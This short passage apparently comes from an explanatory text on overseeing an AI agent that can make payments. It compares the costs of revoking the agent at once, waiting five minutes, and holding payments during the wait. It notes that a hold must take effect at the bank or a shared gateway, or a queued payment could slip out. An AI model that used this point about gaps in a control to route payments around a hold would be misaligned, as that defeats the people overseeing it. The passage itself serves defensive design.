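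For an agent that could lose only $200, revoking at once costs more than it saves. Waiting five minutes is better, because it prevents $700 in losses at a cost of $200. If the company also holds payments during the wait, at $1 per false alarm, it prevents $1,400 in losses at a cost of about $300. The hold has to take effect at the bank or at a gateway that every payment passes through. Otherwise, a payment already in the queue could go out during the wait.
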